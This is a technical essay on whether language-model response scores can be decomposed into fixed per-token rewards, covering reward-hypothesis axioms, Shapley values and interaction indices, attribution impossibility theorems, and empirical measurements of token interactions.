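Words don't vary continuously, so these theorems can't guarantee fixed values for text. But one example can rule fixed values out without the theorems. If each word had a fixed value, adding the same word to two responses would raise or lower both totals equally, so it couldn't change which is larger. Adding "not" reverses people's preference, since they prefer "good" to "terrible" but "not terrible" to "not good".

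### An exact condition for sequences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found an exact condition for sequences of events, which they call histories. A text is a history whose events are tokens. They start from preferences between lotteries, each of which gives various histories with various probabilities, and assume the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

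- Completeness: for any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go in circles.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms guarantee a utility u for every history, such that a lottery is better when its average utility is higher. For text, u is the response score. The axioms don't restrict how u depends on the tokens. A fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, does. For every token t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

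1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

Here t·A is lottery A with t in front of every history, the fractions are probabilities, and ~ means indifference. If γ(t) is 1, the axiom describes a coin toss between two texts. Before the toss, someone must put t in front of one of them, and the person doesn't care which. In terms of utility, the axiom becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

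So an opening token can shrink the differences between possible continuations, but it must shrink them all by the same factor. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are fixed token rewards r(t) with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every token t and every history h that might follow it. When every γ(t) is 1, the utility of a text is a plain sum of fixed values. When some are smaller, each token still has a fixed reward, but tokens before it can discount that reward.

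In the toy reviews, "good" scores 4 points more than "terrible", but "not good" scores 2 points less than "not terrible". The equation therefore holds only if γ("not") = −½. With that value and a reward of 0 for "not", it reproduces every toy score, but the axiom doesn't allow negative factors. Allowing factors above 1 would not help. Bowling and colleagues show that the axiom would then be equivalent to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's Memoryless axiom, under which putting the same token in front of two texts never changes which is better.

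Repetition also violates the axiom. Telling the cook to preheat the oven improves a recipe, but repeating the instruction makes it slightly worse. If the repetition had no effect, the first instruction would have to multiply the value of everything after it by 0, so nothing that followed could change the score.

Continuity fails for people who would not accept any harm in exchange for extra helpfulness, however much they were offered. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops continuity, keeps the other four axioms, and shows that each token can still have a fixed reward, but that the reward is a list of numbers instead of a single number. To compare responses, one compares the totals of the first numbers and uses the later ones only to break ties.

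### Consistency and the choice of state

Fixed values also can't express a preference for consistency. Suppose a style guide accepts American or British spelling but not a mixture. With fixed values for each spelling,

score("color", "favorite") + score("colour", "favourite") = score("color", "favourite") + score("colour", "favorite"),

because both sides contain the same four values. The two consistent texts therefore can't both score higher than the two mixed ones.

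In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied this problem for agents in small simulated environments. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action but not on how the agent got there. One of their examples is a grid in which the agent may choose any direction but must then keep moving in it. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others. They prove that three kinds of task each include cases that no Markov reward can express: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths an agent takes.

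They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside contrived examples, although randomly chosen sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people want done.

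For text, these failures depend on what counts as the state. If the state is only the last word, no reward can enforce consistent spelling. If the state is the entire prefix, a reward can penalize "favourite" whenever "color" came earlier, but then the value of "favourite" depends on the words before it. Bowling and colleagues point out that, in general, the first four axioms are enough for a reward that depends on history, namely the telescoping split from the previous section with utility as U. They object that computing such a reward may require complete memory of the history. This objection is weaker for text because a language model can usually read its whole prefix.

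### How much a sum of fixed values can miss

Suppose a score is 1 if all n parts of a response are present and 0 otherwise, as for a proof in which every step is necessary. Let each part be present half the time, independently of the others. The best additive fit consists of a constant plus a fixed value for each part that is present. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) credits Hammer and Holzman with showing that each part's best value is its Banzhaf value, its average effect over all subsets of the other parts. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a short proof. (The better-known Shapley value averages over orders instead.)

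A part changes the score only if all the other n − 1 parts are present, which is true of one subset in 2ⁿ⁻¹. Its value is therefore 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. A part that is present half the time has a variance of ¼, so the n parts together explain a variance of

n × (1/2ⁿ⁻¹)² × ¼ = n/4ⁿ.

The score is 1 with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its total variance is

1/2ⁿ × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) = (2ⁿ − 1)/4ⁿ.

Dividing the first by the second shows that the best fixed values explain n/(2ⁿ − 1) of the variance.

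In this game, every non-empty group of parts accounts for an equal share of the variance. There are 2ⁿ − 1 such groups, and n of them are single parts, so single parts account for n/(2ⁿ − 1) of the variance, which is the same formula. Allowing values for pairs adds another n(n − 1)/2 shares. The result depends heavily on how often the parts are present, as the last column shows.

| Parts needed | Fixed values | Fixed values and pairs | Fixed values, each part present 90% of the time |
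|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 95% |
| 5 | 16% | 48% | 80% |
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 59% |

A competent policy is closer to the last column. It rarely leaves out more than one or two parts, and if it never leaves out more than one, omitting a given part always lowers the quality by the same amount. Fixed values can therefore describe small departures from a good response even when they describe the full range of responses badly.

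A poor fit can still point training in the right direction. Here the complete response has the highest fitted score, whereas in the toy reviews the fit reverses the order. But the fit gets the differences in score wrong. With ten parts, each present half the time, it gives about 0.009 to a response with nine parts and 0.011 to the complete one, while the true scores are 0 and 1.

### Errors from inserting and deleting parts

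*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measures the misfit differently. It studies models that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from parts of the input. The insertion error for a subset of these parts is the difference between the sum of their contributions and the change in the score when they are restored to a blank input. The deletion error instead uses the drop in the score when the subset is removed from the complete input. The paper adds up the absolute errors over all subsets.

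For the score that needs all its parts, You et al. prove that the total insertion error can be as low as 1. If every part gets a contribution of zero, the sum is right for every subset except the complete one, where it is off by 1. Deletion is harder, because removing any one part lowers the score from 1 to 0, and so does removing all of them. The contributions would each have to be 1 and also add up to 1, which is impossible when there is more than one part.

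For deletion, they prove that a certain linear program gives lower bounds on the total error. They only conjecture that the error grows exponentially with the number of parts, based on solving cases with 2 to 20 parts and fitting a curve. For this score, a short calculation confirms the conjecture. The parts are interchangeable, so equal contributions do as well as any. With an even number of parts d, contributions of 2/d are best, and the total error is the number of ways to choose half the parts, minus 1. That is 251 for 10 parts and 184,755 for 20. The number of subsets grows even faster, so the average error per subset falls from 0.25 for 10 parts to 0.18 for 20.

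Insertion errors appear once a score is the sum of two such conditions on overlapping groups of parts. You et al. again prove a lower bound from a linear program and conjecture exponential growth based on cases with up to 20 parts. They also prove that if the score is a polynomial in the parts, contributions from groups can remove both errors completely, with at most one group for each combination of parts in the polynomial. This requires the right groups, and the theorem doesn't show how to find them.

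### Why researchers assume some structure anyway

If there are no restrictions on how responses are scored, each response's score could be unrelated to every other's, and a learner would have to try the responses one at a time. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (Shin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this problem. In each of T rounds, a learner writes a response token by token and sees a noisy score only when the response is finished. The learner's regret is the total amount by which its scores fall short of the best possible ones.

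If there are n possible tokens and responses have up to L of them, the worst-case regret over T rounds for a fixed prompt is at least on the order of the smaller of √(nᴸT) and T. With 10 possible tokens and responses of 10 tokens, there are ten billion sequences, and in the worst case the learner needs roughly that many rounds before its average regret begins to shrink. Assuming the score is a linear function of a known numerical summary of the text doesn't solve this by itself, because a wrong first token can still ruin the rest of the response.

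If a response's score were the sum of a fixed value for each token, a learner could estimate each value separately, which would solve the problem. A weaker assumption may be enough. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) assumes that the score is a sum of terms for adjacent stretches of text. Such a sum can represent how "not" changes the value of "good", but if the stretches are short, it can't represent a contradiction between distant paragraphs.

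Shin and colleagues assume instead that adding the same token to two texts of equal length never widens the gap between their scores:

|u(y followed by t) − u(z followed by t)| ≤ |u(y) − u(z)|.

Additive scores satisfy this assumption with equality, because the new token adds the same amount to both texts. Under this assumption and some technical ones, regret for a fixed prompt grows no faster than about nL × T^(2/3), so it no longer depends exponentially on length. A learner can choose the token that looks best at each step.

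Negation also violates this assumption. Suppose "very" and "not" each score 0 alone, and "very good" scores +3. Adding "good" to both then widens the gap between their scores from 0 to 4. Shin and colleagues tested the assumption on two public datasets and found that the gap between texts tended to shrink as their shared endings grew longer. But they measured the gap between a language model's internal representations of the texts, not between quality scores. They also report averages, while their proofs require the inequality to hold for every pair of texts.

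## Shapley values and interaction indices

When a score can't be split into fixed token values, we can still divide it among the tokens of a single response, but the shares depend on the order in which we add the words. In "not terrible", adding the words from left to right gave "not" 0 and "terrible" +1, while the opposite order gave them +3 and −2. The standard remedy, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s, is to average each word's share over every possible order. "Not" then gets (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 and "terrible" gets (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5.

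### The formula and its axioms

For a response with n parts, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = sum over every S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, list four axioms that only this formula satisfies:

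- Efficiency: the values add up to the score of the complete response, measured from the score of an empty one.
- Dummy: a part that never changes the score gets zero.
- Symmetry: two parts that have the same effect in every context get the same value.
- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two others, such as one for helpfulness and one for style, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

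A short argument shows why there is only one such formula. Take a game with a single non-zero Möbius coefficient, m(S). Parts outside S never change the score, so they get zero. The members of S are interchangeable, so they get equal values, and by efficiency those values add up to m(S). Each member therefore gets m(S)/|S|. Every game is a sum of games like this, so by linearity

φᵢ = sum of m(S)/|S| over every S that contains i.

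In "not terrible", each word gets its own score plus half of the pair's coefficient of +3, which again gives 1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "terrible". In "not good", "not" gets −1.5 and "good" gets +0.5, whereas the left-to-right split gave the negative score to "good".

### Three faults with equal Shapley values

Equal sharing hides the difference between a part's own effect and its share of a joint effect. Suppose a response has two sentences, A and B, and scores −1. Each sentence might contain a separate small insult. Alternatively, A might give a stranger's street and B the house number, which are harmful only together. Or both might state the same wrong dose of a medicine, where either sentence alone would mislead the reader.

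| Game | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley values | Interaction | Score after removing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Either suffices | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | +1 | −1 |

For two parts, the interaction is the pair's Möbius coefficient. Removing one of the two sentences halves the harm in the additive game, eliminates it when both are needed to cause harm, and leaves it unchanged when either is enough on its own. An editor with only the Shapley values couldn't tell which of these effects to expect.

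In *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018), a positive index means that both parts are needed, as when a score is the minimum of two ratings, and a negative index means that either part suffices, as when the score is the maximum. This convention applies to benefits, and the signs are reversed when the combined effect is a harm, as in the table.

A simpler measure, the leave-one-out score, does distinguish the three games. A part's leave-one-out score is the score of the complete response minus the score of the response without that part. Each sentence scores −0.5 in the first game, −1 in the second and 0 in the third. In Möbius terms, the leave-one-out score counts m(S) in full for every member of S, while the Shapley value counts m(S)/|S|. Leave-one-out scores therefore don't generally add up to the response score. They total −2 when both sentences are needed and 0 when either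 suffices. Two harmless sentences would also score 0 each, so the measure can't distinguish them from two sentences that each suffice to do the harm.

Tokens can affect the score and still have Shapley values of zero. For example, an opening or closing quotation mark is an error without the other, but having both or neither is fine. If an error scores −1, this is an exclusive-or game in which each mark alone scores −1 and the pair scores 0. Each mark lowers the score by 1 if it is added first and raises it by 1 if it is added second, so both Shapley values are zero. The interaction is +2, and each leave-one-out score is +1.

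Kumar and colleagues describe an invented admissions rule with the same structure. The rule computes g + d − 2gd, where g is the applicant's gender and d is the department, each coded as +1 or −1. It admits the applicant if the result is positive, which happens only when g and d differ. For an applicant with both equal to +1, knowing either one alone raises the expected result from 0 to 1, and knowing both brings it back to 0. Gender therefore gets a Shapley value of zero, although it plainly affects admission.

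### Giving numbers to pairs

An interaction index gives numbers to groups of parts. For a pair i and j, the starting point is the difference between what j adds when i is present and what it adds when i is absent:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

Here T is the set of other parts already present. With two parts, T is empty and Δᵢⱼ is the pair's Möbius coefficient. With more parts, Δᵢⱼ usually depends on T, and the interaction indices differ in how they average it over T.

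Suppose a grader gives one point for each of three steps in a proof, plus a bonus of 6 points if all three are there. The complete proof scores 9, and each step has a Shapley value of 3. The Möbius coefficients are 1 for each step, 0 for each pair and 6 for the group of three. For any two steps, Δ is 0 if the third is missing and 6 if it is present. An index that stops at pairs must assign the bonus to single steps or pairs, even though the bonus depends on all three steps together.

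**The Shapley interaction index** treats the pair as one fused part and puts the parts in a random order. It then averages Δ over the sets that come before the fused pair. In the proof, the third step comes before the pair half the time, so each pair gets 3. For a group S, the general formula is

I(S) = sum over every T outside S of [(n − |T| − |S|)! |T|! / (n − |S| + 1)!] × Δ_S(T),

where Δ_S extends Δᵢⱼ to larger groups. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, give the equivalent Möbius form, in which S receives m(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1) from every group T that contains it. For single parts this is the Shapley value, and since the Shapley values already account for the whole score, adding the numbers for pairs exceeds it. The total for the proof is 9 + 9 = 18.

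*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derives the index from linearity, dummy, symmetry and a recursive axiom. For a pair, the recursive axiom sets the interaction to the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus its value when j is always absent. In the proof, a step's Shapley value is 4 if another step is always present and 1 if that step is always absent, so the interaction is again 3.

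*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) introduced the **Shapley-Taylor index**, whose values do add up to the full score. One chooses a maximum group size k. Each group smaller than k gets only its own Möbius coefficient. For a group of size k, one puts all the parts in a random order, without fusing any, and takes Δ at the set of parts that come before every member of the group. The group gets the average of Δ over all orders. With k = 2, each step of the proof gets 1. The third step comes before both members of a pair in a third of all orders, so each pair gets 2. In general, the coefficient of a group larger than k is divided equally among its subsets of size k.

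**n-Shapley values**, from Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, start with the ordinary Shapley values and correct them for what the larger groups receive. When n is 2, each pair keeps its Shapley interaction index, and each part's value becomes

φᵢ − ½ × (sum of the interactions between i and every other part).

For a step in the proof, this gives 3 − ½ × (3 + 3) = 0. For larger n, the procedure continues one group size at a time, with the Bernoulli numbers (1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on) as weights. The values always add up to the full score, and when n equals the number of parts, they are the Möbius coefficients.

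**Faith-Shap**, from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treats the problem as curve fitting. It chooses numbers for all groups of up to ℓ parts so that, for each subset S, the numbers of the groups inside S add up to something close to v(S). The fit must be exact for the empty and the complete response. For the other subsets it minimizes the squared error, with each S weighted in proportion to

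(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. If ℓ is 1, the result is the ordinary Shapley values, so they too are a best additive fit, with different weights from the Banzhaf values of the previous section. If ℓ is 2, each step of the proof gets 0 and each pair gets 3.

| Method | Each step | Each pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 3 | | 9 |
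| Shapley interaction index | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values agree here but not in general. If a group of four parts has a coefficient of 1, each pair in it gets 3/10 under Faith-Shap, 1/3 under n-Shapley values and 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor.

### Which index to prefer

Dhamdhere and colleagues use a game of the same form, with a bonus of c, to argue for their own index. A step is worth 1 point alone, so a method that gives it less than 1, or even a negative number, seems wrong. They calculate the corrected value as 1 − c/3, but their own formula gives 1 − c/6. Their objection still holds, although the value turns negative only when the bonus is above 6, not above 3 as they state.

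The case for Faith-Shap is that its numbers better predict the scores of incomplete proofs. Proofs with one step score 1 and proofs with two steps score 2. For these proofs, the Shapley-Taylor numbers add up to 1 and 4, and the Faith-Shap numbers add up to 0 and 3. Over the six incomplete, non-empty proofs, the squared errors total 12 for Shapley-Taylor and 6 for Faith-Shap.

Tsai and colleagues give a starker example with 11 people working on a task. One person alone earns nothing, and a group of two or more earns one unit per person minus 0.1 for every pair, because some pairs don't cooperate. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, as if pairs helped. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the rule. Shapley-Taylor gets the sign wrong because it bases each person's number only on what that person earns alone, which leaves the whole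 total to be divided among the pairs.

An average can't show that an interaction changes sign. Suppose an argument scores 1 if it includes at least two of three supporting reasons, and 0 otherwise. Any two reasons have an interaction of +1 if the third is missing, because both are needed, and −1 if it is present, because either is enough. The Shapley interaction index, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap all assign every pair zero. Shapley-Taylor assigns 1/3, because the third reason is missing in two thirds of the cases it averages. Dhamdhere and colleagues treat the zero as a defect of the Shapley interaction index, but 1/3 doesn't show the change of sign either.

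Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are identical and recover the individual terms of the model exactly when no group larger than the chosen limit interacts. So if the three differ for a response, some larger group of tokens must be interacting.

### What the indices cost

Exact calculation generally requires scoring every subset of the words, or 32,768 texts for a 15-word response. Shapley-Taylor is a partial exception, because its values for groups smaller than k can be calculated from the scores of those groups and their subsets alone. Faith-Shap is manageable if one knows in advance that only small groups interact.

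Otherwise one has to sample. Tsai and colleagues used 15-word film reviews and a model that predicts whether a review is positive. They counted how many texts the model had to score before the average squared error for word pairs fell below 0.001. Faith-Shap needed 887 texts, Shapley-Taylor 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. They estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the other two from random orders, so part of the gap may come from the sampling method.

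Bordt and von Luxburg score every subset, which is feasible only for small problems. When each score is an average over random replacements, it also has sampling error. In a test with ten inputs, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but a seven-way one only well enough to detect it.

To save effort, Dhamdhere and colleagues picked out the most influential words with another attribution method and measured interactions only among those. This could miss words whose individual effects cancel, like the quotation marks above, but it did find ordinary negation. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", one pair of words had an interaction equal to 78% of the total change in the model's score. Tsai and colleagues also found a strongly positive interaction for "never forgot", although each word had a negative value on its own.

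### What it means to remove a token

All these formulas take the scores v(S) as given, but a response with half its words missing has no natural score, so researchers have to choose how to handle the missing words. Dhamdhere and colleagues replaced an absent word's internal representation with zeros, while Tsai and colleagues deleted the word and closed the gap. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) studies agents that act in simulated environments. It replaces an action with one sampled from a baseline policy, which can be uniformly random, a fixed reference policy or the agent's current policy.

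These choices define different games. For "not good", deleting words gives Shapley values of −1.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". We can instead resample the missing words from the first example policy used for prefix values, which is equally likely to write "good" or "terrible", both at the start and after "not".

| Words kept | Score with deletion | Average score with resampling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
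| "not" | 0 | 0 |
| "good", in second place | +2 | −1 |
| both | −1 | −1 |

The third row differs because this policy writes "good" as the second word only after "not", so resampling the first word always restores "not". The Shapley values become 0 for "not" and −1 for "good", which moves the blame to "good" even though the scorer and the review are unchanged. Deletion suits an editor who wants to know how the text would read without a word, while resampling is closer to what happens in training.

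Blanking or deleting parts of a response also produces texts unlike the complete responses the reward model was trained on, so its scores for the leftover words may reflect little more than how the network extrapolates. If a response has n parts, only one of the 2ⁿ subsets is a response that the policy wrote. The total to be divided is also uncertain, because it depends on the score of an empty response.

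Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, discuss this "off-the-manifold" problem for machine learning models in general. They distinguish three ways to fill in a missing input: a fixed baseline value, a random value drawn independently of the other inputs, or a random value consistent with the remaining inputs. They adopt the third, which is the only one that keeps the inputs realistic.

Realistic replacement has its own problem, because an input can then get credit for what it reveals about the others. Kumar and colleagues take a model that computes 3x₁ + x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. If the inputs are independent, the Shapley values are 3 and 1. As the correlation between the inputs approaches 1, both values approach 2, although the model hasn't changed. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that interaction indices have the same problem.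 Shapley-Taylor satisfies the paper's null axiom, a version of the dummy axiom for the model itself, when replacements are chosen without regard to the other inputs, but not when they must be consistent with them. Bordt and von Luxburg's recovery theorem also needs replacements chosen without regard to the other inputs, unless the inputs are independent, which the words of a sentence are not.

### Measuring what Shapley values leave out

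Shapley residuals, which Kumar and colleagues introduced, measure how far each part of a response is from having one fixed effect on the score. The calculation treats every subset of the parts as a corner of a cube, with an edge between any two subsets that differ by one part. For part i, it labels each edge that adds i with the resulting change in score, and labels all the other edges 0. It then finds the function on the corners whose differences along the edges are closest to these labels in squared error. The fit is exact if and only if i has the same effect in every context. The function's rise from the empty to the complete response is i's Shapley value, and the errors left on the edges are i's residual.

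A part's residual is zero exactly when the part interacts with no other part. For two parts, the residual's length (the square root of its summed squares) is half the absolute value of the pair's Möbius coefficient. It is 0 in the additive game, 0.5 when both parts are needed, 0.5 when either suffices, and 1 in the exclusive-or game. A nonzero length therefore indicates an interaction that the Shapley value doesn't show, but one needs the interaction's sign to tell whether removing one sentence would cure a harm or leave it unchanged.

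Residuals for groups of inputs can show which inputs interact. Kumar and colleagues compare the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃. When every input is 1, both models output 3 and all the Shapley values are 1. In the second model, x₂ and x₃ each have a non-zero residual, but the pair has a residual of zero, so they interact only with each other.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. For one light level, knowing the light raised the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour was unknown, but lowered it by 0.24 if the hour was known to be 10. The large residual shows that the light matters even though its average effect is only −0.04. Computing exact residuals requires evaluating every subset of the parts, which is feasible for at most about 20 to 30 parts. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether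 residuals would help people make better decisions.

### Impossibility results and the replies

Shapley values can fail to show even simple things, such as whether increasing an input would raise a model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every attribution method that, like Shapley values, has two properties. The attributions add up to the output minus the average output over some baseline inputs, and in an additive model each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

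Suppose someone uses such attributions to decide which of two behaviours a model shows near a given input, such as rising or falling. By the theorem, the test's worst-case success rates for rising and falling models add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. This is because the attribution also depends on baseline inputs far from the given one. Changing a model only far from the input can therefore give its attribution any desired value, so a rising model and a falling model can have identical attributions.

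The theorem assumes continuous inputs and a class of models rich enough to allow this bending, as neural networks are. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. A token that is either present or absent has only two, but a similar argument works for two-part games. Choose any Shapley values φ_A and φ_B and any leave-one-out score x for part A. Then set

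v(A) = 2φ_A − x, v(B) = φ_A + φ_B − x, v(both) = φ_A + φ_B.

This game has the chosen Shapley values and the chosen leave-one-out score, so without further assumptions, Shapley values carry no information about what removing part A would do. The three games with equal values are examples of this construction, with x equal to −0.5, −1 and 0.

A worst-case theorem might not matter for models that people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Shapley values did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients, which measure only the effect of tiny changes, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

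Their remedy is to test the model directly. To find out whether deleting a sentence would repair a response, one can delete it and score what remains. This takes one extra evaluation, while exact Shapley values take 2ⁿ. Direct tests require many more evaluations when they cover many possible changes at once. In one of their examples, checking whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 evaluations.

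Defenders of Shapley values accept the theorem but dispute how widely it applies. Bordt and von Luxburg show that the values are exactly right for any model that adds up a separate function of each input, even if those functions are nonlinear. Enouen and Liu show that Shapley values are enough to answer every question about a class of models if and only if no model in the class has interactions. Faith-Shap is enough if and only if no interaction involves more than ℓ inputs.

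Enouen and Liu therefore propose training an additive model on the same task and trusting the Shapley values if the additive model matches the original model's accuracy. Additive models often do so on tabular data. On images and text, they describe the gap in accuracy as extremely large, which is a reason to distrust Shapley values for single words unless an additive model has matched the accuracy of the model in question.

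## How much tokens interact in language models

Additive models lose a lot of accuracy on text, but that loss doesn't show how strongly words interact or how many interact at once. To measure both, researchers hide many subsets of a text's words, record how a language model's output changes, and test which simple formulas predict the changes. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) did this in *SPEX* for texts of up to about 2,000 words. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) predicted the changes equally well with about a tenth as many masked copies of each text.

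### Fitting a formula to masked texts

A masked copy keeps each word or replaces it with a placeholder token, so a text of n words has 2ⁿ possible copies. One number describes the model's output for each copy. For a film-review classifier, it is the raw score for "positive", before conversion to a probability. For a question-answering model, it measures how much probability the model still assigns to the answer it gave for the complete text.

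These numbers form a coalition game f(S), where S is the set of visible words. Möbius coefficients could describe this game, but small errors in the outputs can grow large in them. Both papers therefore use Fourier coefficients, one for every group of words T:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × sum over every S of (−1)^|S∩T| × f(S)

The exponent counts how many of T's words are visible. A copy counts with a plus sign if that number is even and a minus sign if it is odd. The coefficients reproduce every output exactly:

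f(S) = sum over every T of (−1)^|S∩T| × F(T)

In the toy review "not good", the output is 0 with both words hidden, 0 with only "not" visible, +2 with only "good" visible and −1 with both visible. The coefficient for the empty group is the average output, 0.25. The other coefficients are 0.75 for "not", −0.25 for "good" and −0.75 for the pair, and their squares add up to the variance of the outputs. The two single words account for 53% of the variance and the pair for 47%.

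To measure how well a formula predicts the outputs, both papers use

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average output).

A perfect formula has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. The best additive formula keeps only the average and the single-word coefficients, so its R² for "not good" is 0.53. For real texts, the researchers estimate R² using random masks that hide about half the words.

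### How much an additive formula misses

Kang and colleagues tested film reviews and two sets of questions. In HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, they hid sentences. In DROP, where questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage, they hid words. The table gives the average R² of formulas that include single parts only, single parts and pairs, or single parts, pairs and triples. The last column is for SPEX, which searches for important groups without trying them all. Gaps mark cases where there were too many groups to fit a formula.

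| Text | Single parts | With pairs | With triples | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | | | 0.76 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | | | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | | | 0.63 |

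A formula that adds up a separate contribution from each part of the text explains most of the variation for film reviews but often less than half for questions. The task seems to matter more than the number of parts. With 8 to 15 parts, the additive fit reaches 0.84 for reviews but only 0.38 for HotpotQA questions, where one fact is often useless without another.

Shapley values predict these outputs much worse than the best additive formula does. Their R² is 0.62 for the shortest reviews. For all reviews of 32 words or more it is negative, so always predicting the average would be better. Shapley values are an additive fit that gives most weight to nearly empty and nearly complete texts, while these tests hide about half the words. Errors in estimating the Shapley values from samples probably add to the problem.

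Butler and colleagues used four datasets:

- film reviews of 256 to 512 words, with the small classifier DistilBERT;
- HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, with a small Llama model;
- DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, also with a small Llama model;
- captioned photographs from MS-COCO, with 60 to 85 parts, where the parts are patches of the image and words of the caption. The output measures how well CLIP, a model of images and text, matches a photograph to its caption.

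Their method trains a set of small decision trees to predict the output from the mask. Each tree sorts the masked copies by whether one word is visible, then by whether another is, and so on, which lets words on the same branch interact. The method then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest.

They also varied the number of masked copies, from 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word review. The additive fit levelled off as the number grew, so a lack of data did not cause its errors. The fit with interactions kept improving and was about 15 to 25% more faithful on average.

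### Few interactions, mostly among few words

About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full fit for the film reviews and the captioned photographs. A 300-word review has 44,850 pairs of words, so the formula leaves out nearly all the pairs and at least a third of the single words.

Groups with large interactions also tend to contain smaller groups with large interactions. Butler and colleagues tested this by taking the largest coefficients for a text, removing one member at a time from each group, and checking whether the remaining group was also on the list. Suppose the list is the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three pass fully, and {1, 3} passes half the test because {1} is on the list but {3} isn't, so the average rate is 7/8. For 20 reviews and 20 captioned photographs, the rate was always above 80%.

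The researchers found these coefficients with SPEX, which doesn't assume this nesting, so the method didn't create the pattern. But the rate is a lenient measure. Removing the word from a single-word group leaves the empty group, which will usually be on the list because its coefficient is the average output. A stricter measure, which requires every smaller group inside an interaction to be on the list, fell somewhat as the list grew longer.

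Nesting can also fail completely, as with the quotation marks in the previous section, where each mark alone has a coefficient of zero and only the pair matters. In simulations, the decision trees did poorly when a few large interactions had no smaller ones inside them, so ProxySPEX could miss such interactions.

Kang and colleagues report that interactions usually involve fewer than five parts, but they searched for groups of up to about five, so they would have missed most larger ones. The fits for short texts are better evidence. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, single words, pairs and triples together explain 99% of the variation, leaving almost nothing for larger groups. For HotpotQA questions with 8 to 15 sentences, groups of up to four explain 84%. For long texts, SPEX leaves between a quarter and a half of the variation unexplained, which could come from larger groups or from many interactions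 too weak to detect.

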